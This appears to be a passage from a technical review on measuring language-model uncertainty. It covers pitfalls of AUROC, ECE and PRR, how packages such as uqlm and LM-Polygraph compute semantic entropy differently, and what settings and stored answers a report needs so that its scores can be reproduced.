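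Pooling different tasks can also inflate a measure's score. Vashurin and colleagues combined the outputs from all tasks and grouped them by length. For outputs of 139 to 210 characters, the degree measure had a PRR of 0.78, but with the same judge it had only 0.21 to 0.31 on summaries and translations separately. The average AlignScore was below 0.1 for summaries and above 0.8 for translations. A measure could therefore do well on the pooled outputs just by assigning higher uncertainty to summaries than to translations, so the PRR of 0.78 is weak evidence that the degree measure detects errors in long text.

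### Comparing language models with one measure

The benchmarks above compare measures on the same language model. Their metrics can be misleading when used to decide which of several models gives more trustworthy answers.

AUROC can fall when a model improves. Suppose a model answers each of ten questions five times. It gets six questions right with five identical answers each, three wrong with scattered answers, and one wrong with five identical answers. The AUROC of agreement is 0.875. A better model answers the three questions that had scattered answers correctly and consistently, and nothing else changes. It has one error instead of four, but AUROC falls to 0.5 because all ten questions now have the same agreement score.

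A model with lower raw entropy is not necessarily more accurate. A model that always repeats itself has an entropy of 0 even if half its answers are wrong. Another model might give the right answer in four of five samples on every question and the same wrong answer in the fifth, which gives an entropy of 0.50 although its majority answer is always right. Setting both models to the same temperature does not help, because their training may have concentrated their probabilities to different degrees. Müller and colleagues found that instruction tuning often pushed nearly all the probability onto one option. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same pattern, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept a wider spread.

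Calibration error can reflect accuracy. If a model always states 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate. In Wang and Zhang's TriviaQA results, a single stated confidence had an ECE of 0.48 for Qwen3-4B, which got 52% of the questions wrong, and 0.05 for GPT-5-mini, which got 11% wrong. Wang and Zhang caution that stronger models' lower calibration errors may largely reflect their accuracy. Müller and colleagues therefore show the distribution of confidence scores alongside ECE.

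PRR is designed to remove the effect of average answer quality, so it does not solve the problem. On TriviaQA, the eigenvalue sum had a PRR of 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.58 for Stable LM, although the average quality of their answers was 0.81 and 0.73.

For choosing a model, the share of questions it can answer at a required accuracy is more useful than AUROC. On TriviaQA, the degree measure had an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen3-4B and 0.74 for GPT-5-mini, while the models' accuracies were 48% and 88%. If we assume, for illustration, that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal width, a user who needs 95% of accepted answers to be right could accept about 7% of Qwen3-4B's answers and about half of GPT-5-mini's, even though GPT-5-mini has the lower AUROC.

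## Code, data and reporting needed to reproduce a score

Two people can apply semantic entropy to the same five answers about Australia's capital and correctly report different numbers, 0.67 and 0.58. The first is the entropy of the three-to-two split of the answers. The second is the confidence score that the software package uqlm computes by dividing the entropy by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1. Packages save users from programming each measure, but reproducing a score also requires the exact settings and usually the answers.

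### What a common interface fixes

A common interface fixes the input and output formats, so a user can switch uncertainty measures by changing a name in the code. It doesn't specify the model version or settings, and often doesn't specify how to interpret the resulting number.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *UQLM*, describe uqlm, a Python package from the healthcare company CVS Health. Using it takes three steps:

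1. Connect a language model and choose one or more scorers, such as exact match or discrete semantic entropy.
2. Call `generate_and_score` with a list of prompts. For each prompt, uqlm collects an original response and several further samples. A user who already has answers can call `score` instead.
3. Read the confidence score for each response, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the responses agree more.

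Scorers that compare responses work with any chat model, while others need token probabilities. When the `use_best` option is on, uqlm returns the most common response from the most probable group of responses with the same meaning. This can change the answer the user sees, and therefore both the accuracy and the scores.

LM-Polygraph, the software behind the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, returns uncertainty scores, which are higher when the model is less certain. It works with local models and any service with an OpenAI-compatible interface. The method table in LM-Polygraph's *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models* has 37 entries, nine of which are black-box.

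An example on the same page prints a result with four fields: the uncertainty, the prompt, the answer and the model's name. It omits the temperature, the number of samples and the entailment model. The example gives a mean token entropy of −6.50. Entropy over tokens cannot be negative, so the number probably comes from a different measure, which the result does not identify.

*UncertaintyZoo* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) provides 29 methods through one interface. Most need token probabilities or internal states, and only a few, such as SPUQ, can work from text alone. The scores also differ in direction. "Maximum probability" rises with confidence, while "least confidence" is 1 minus that probability, so it falls.

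*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), from November 2026, is the newest of the four packages and covers machine learning in general. It divides the work into transforming a model, representing its uncertainty, turning that into a number, and evaluating the number on a task. For language models, it offers semantic entropy and a von Neumann entropy of the similarities between answers. Both run on models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

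| Package | Input | Access to the target model | Higher score means | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uqlm | prompts or stored answers | text only for some scorers | more confident | ranking and calibration against an answer key |
| LM-Polygraph | prompts | text only for some methods | more uncertain | benchmark command with configuration files |
| UncertaintyZoo | a model and an input | mostly token probabilities or internal states | depends on the method | correlation with correctness |
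| probly | a model and inputs | Hugging Face models, for its language measures | more uncertain | rejecting doubtful answers, spotting unfamiliar inputs, choosing data to label |

An evaluation can be hard to interpret when it is unclear what high and low values mean. Wu and colleagues tested their methods on finding vulnerabilities in code and correlated each score with correctness, coded as 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A useful uncertainty score should then have a negative correlation. But for CodeBERT, a small model trained on code, the correlation was +0.106 for least confidence and −0.106 for maximum probability. Either CodeBERT was right more often when it was less confident, or 1 marked a wrong prediction.

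The strongest correlation for CodeBERT, −0.953, is for "average probability", which Wu and colleagues describe as comparing the predicted probabilities with the correct labels. A user scoring a new input does not have those labels.

Hofman and colleagues write that uncertainty methods lack a standardized evaluation protocol, and they hope probly will help establish one. Their benchmark uses images and tables, with language models only as a demonstration, so it does not yet provide such a protocol for text.

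### Semantic entropy in two packages

Let H be the discrete semantic entropy and m the number of samples drawn in addition to the original response. The score described in CVS Health's *Normalized Semantic Negentropy* is then

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log(m+1)}.$$

The divisor is the entropy when all m + 1 responses have different meanings. For the Australian example, with one original response and four samples, C = 1 − 0.67/1.61 = 0.58.

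LM-Polygraph does not normalize its version of semantic entropy. According to its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, two settings determine the formula. One controls whether the probability of a meaning comes from token probabilities (the default) or from counts. The other, "mean" or "direct", controls how the code combines these probabilities. The table applies both packages to five answers, using counts.

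| Split of five answers | LM-Polygraph, "mean" | LM-Polygraph, "direct" | uqlm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| 3–2 | 0.67 | 1.65 | 0.58 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

The "mean" setting reproduces discrete semantic entropy. The "direct" setting adds −p log p once for every answer instead of once for every meaning, so Canberra's term counts three times and Sydney's twice. This makes a 3–2 split score as more uncertain than five unrelated answers. A user can therefore change the rankings by changing one word in the settings.

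The default version, which uses token probabilities, can return a negative number because it adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers in a group, including exact repeats. Suppose a model answers "Canberra." with probability 0.6 and "Sydney." with probability 0.4, and five draws produce three of the first and two of the second. The group totals are 1.8 and 0.8, and the result is −0.26. Another setting, off by default, counts each distinct wording once and gives the correct 0.67.

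**Logarithm base.** LM-Polygraph uses natural logarithms. With base 2, the entropy in the example would be 0.97 instead of 0.67. The uqlm score would stay at 0.58, because the base cancels when one logarithm is divided by another.

**Number of responses.** Normalizing makes the score depend on the sample size. If a model gives two answers equally often, an evenly split sample has a uqlm score of 0.61 with six responses and 0.77 with twenty, even though the model's behavior is the same. Requesting five samples gives six responses in total, because the original response is also counted.

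The name "semantic_negentropy" also refers to a uqlm scorer that uses token probabilities. CVS Health's *Semantic Negentropy (Token-Probability-Based)* gives the divisor for this scorer as log m, not log(m + 1). If m means the same in both formulas, an entropy of 0.67 with four samples gives a score of 0.51 with log m and 0.58 with log(m + 1).

By default, uqlm and LM-Polygraph both compare answers with the entailment model microsoft/deberta-large-mnli, according to CVS Health's *Semantic Entropy* and LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.deberta*. But using the same model does not guarantee the same groups. The uqlm function that groups answers takes the question as an optional input, according to CVS Health's *uqlm.nli.cluster.SemanticClusterer*, and a one-word answer such as "Canberra" is hard to judge without the question.

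By default, uqlm also cuts each response to 2,000 characters before the comparison, according to CVS Health's *Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification*. That is roughly 500 tokens of English, or about a fifth of the average response to the expert-level GPQA questions in the study by Müller and colleagues. Two long solutions that begin alike but reach different conclusions could therefore count as equivalent.

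**Refusals.** Both packages define semantic entropy over all the responses, with no separate rule for refusals. With three answers of "Canberra" and two refusals, the entropy is 0.67 if the refusals form one group, 0.95 if each counts as its own meaning, and 0 if the user removes them first. Users of uqlm can supply a function that edits each response, such as one that gives every refusal the same wording, but that function then becomes part of the measure.

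Like semantic entropy, SPUQ, the measure based on reworded prompts, is affected. The formula given earlier divides by the sum of the prompt similarities, but UncertaintyZoo divides by the number of prompts. In the earlier example, with prompt similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, this lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.60. Even if every answer agreed, the score would be only 0.80.

### Versions and defaults

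The same line of code can produce a different score after an update. CVS Health's *Release Notes* (2026) list several relevant changes to uqlm:

- Version 0.5.0 replaced the scorer "normalized_probability" with "sequence_probability", which adjusts for length by default.
- Version 0.5.4 corrected how users specify the model that turns answers into vectors.
- Version 0.5.8 fixed the calculation of non-contradiction for long texts and the bounds of the score based on the number of meanings.

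The project remains active. Bouchard and Chauhan list version 0.6.8, signed on November 8, 2026, as the current release. LM-Polygraph changes more slowly. In July 2026, its *Basic usage* guide still gave 0.5.0 as the latest stable release and warned that newer code might be unstable. The guide also notes that the default benchmark configurations are in LM-Polygraph's repository but not in the package that users normally install. Repeating a benchmark therefore requires both the repository and the package.

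Auxiliary models can also become unavailable. To tune a weighted combination of scores, uqlm grades answers against an answer key, originally with a model from the company Vectara. Version 0.4.0 replaced that model because access to it had become restricted, and by default the language model that wrote the answers now grades them. Weights tuned before and after this change may differ even if the questions and answers are identical. Self-grading also carries the risk of shared errors that Santilli and colleagues warn about.

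### Why stored answers matter

Once OpenAI shuts down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 in April 2027, other people will be able to check a score computed with that version only if the model's answers were stored. They can use those answers to correct a mistake in the formula or try a measure developed after the shutdown.

Stored answers also make comparisons fairer. If two measures score different samples, one may do better only because its samples were more informative. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026, February version), a study of science and math questions, presents software that stores each stage of the computation. It generates the answers once, and every method scores the same text. If someone changes one method, only the steps that depend on it have to run again.

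The benchmark used ten responses per prompt from each of 12 models, on 250 questions from each of eight datasets. Each multiple-choice question became four prompts, one for each option. This makes 57,500 responses per model, except for one expensive model that gave half as many on GPQA. The total is 685,000 responses.

According to a later version of the study, Müller and colleagues released the code for all four methods, the exact software versions, a definition of the computing environment and every confidence score. With these, anyone can redraw the calibration plots or compute another summary metric. But they did not release the responses, so nobody can use the release to test a new entailment model or similarity measure on the same text.

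The models are all open-weight, so other researchers can download them and generate new responses if they have enough computing power. They could not do this with a hosted model that no longer exists. Storage is a much smaller obstacle than computation. Even if all 685,000 responses had 2,403 tokens, the longest average for any dataset, they would take up less than 7 GB as plain text, at about four characters per token. *LUQ*, a 2025 paper on another toolkit (not the long-text method of the same name), also describes the cost of repeated sampling as an obstacle to building datasets for this research.

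Some measures can't be computed from stored answers alone. Someone who has only five answers to one prompt can later compute semantic entropy, the degree measure, Kernel Language Entropy or any other function of those texts. They can't compute SPUQ, which needs answers to reworded prompts, or recover a stated confidence that the model was never asked for. A researcher who expects a model to become unavailable should also ask for its confidence in each answer and collect answers to a few rewordings of the prompt. Token probabilities are also worth keeping if the model provides them, and LM-Polygraph's `lm_polygraph.utils.api_with_uncertainty` module describes a way to score them later.

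The comparisons between answers are also worth storing. LM-Polygraph groups answers using a matrix of pairwise comparisons (*Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_classes*), so someone with that matrix can check the groups without rerunning the entailment model.

### A minimal specification

A report has to include an item if changing that item alone could change the score or the verdict on how good the score is. The list below gives these items for the five steps from prompt to evaluated score. The entries describe the Australian example, with invented settings.

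| Item | Entry for the Canberra example |
|---|---|
| Target model and date | gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, queried on December 5, 2026 |
| Prompt | "What is the capital of Australia?", no system prompt, a new conversation each time |
| Decoding settings | reasoning effort low; no temperature sent |
| Number of samples | five, all included in the score; the user sees the first |
| Comparison function | microsoft/deberta-large-mnli, with the question placed before each answer; two answers match if each entails the other; each new answer is compared with the first member of every group, in the order drawn; refusals form one group |
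| Aggregation | U(x): discrete semantic entropy, natural logarithm, not normalized; C(x, y): share of the five answers that match y |
| Rescaling data | isotonic regression on 500 labeled questions, with the same model and settings |
| Correctness judge | a program that accepts an answer if it names Canberra and no other city |
| Released outputs | the five answers with times, the pairwise comparisons, the groups, the labeled questions and the code with version numbers |

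Another person can recompute every number from this record. The groups have three and two members, so U(x) = 0.67. If the user saw the answer "Canberra.", its confidence before rescaling is 3/5. The calibration table in the section on probabilities converts this to a final confidence of 0.38. A report that gave only "confidence 0.6" or only "confidence 0.38" would leave readers unsure whether the number had been rescaled.

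Settings that seem optional, such as the system prompt, can change the result. The benchmark by Müller and colleagues used no system prompts except for Magistral-Small-2507, an open model from Mistral that reasons before answering only when given a particular system prompt. If two people report the model's name but no settings, one may therefore have tested it with reasoning and the other without.

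Even with a complete specification, new answers may give a different score. If the model's true shares are 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney, the number of Canberra answers in a sample of five can vary from one run to the next, even with identical settings.

| New split, in either direction | Probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 58% | 0.67 |
| 4–1 | 34% | 0.50 |
| 5–0 | 9% | 0 |

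The second person would get a different number 42% of the time even though nothing had changed. Recomputing a score from stored answers should give the same value, apart from rounding, so any larger difference points to the code or the settings. With new answers, only averages over many questions should match. For 500 independent questions like this one, the average entropy would typically differ by about 0.01 between two runs, so a difference of 0.05 would suggest that the model or a setting had changed.
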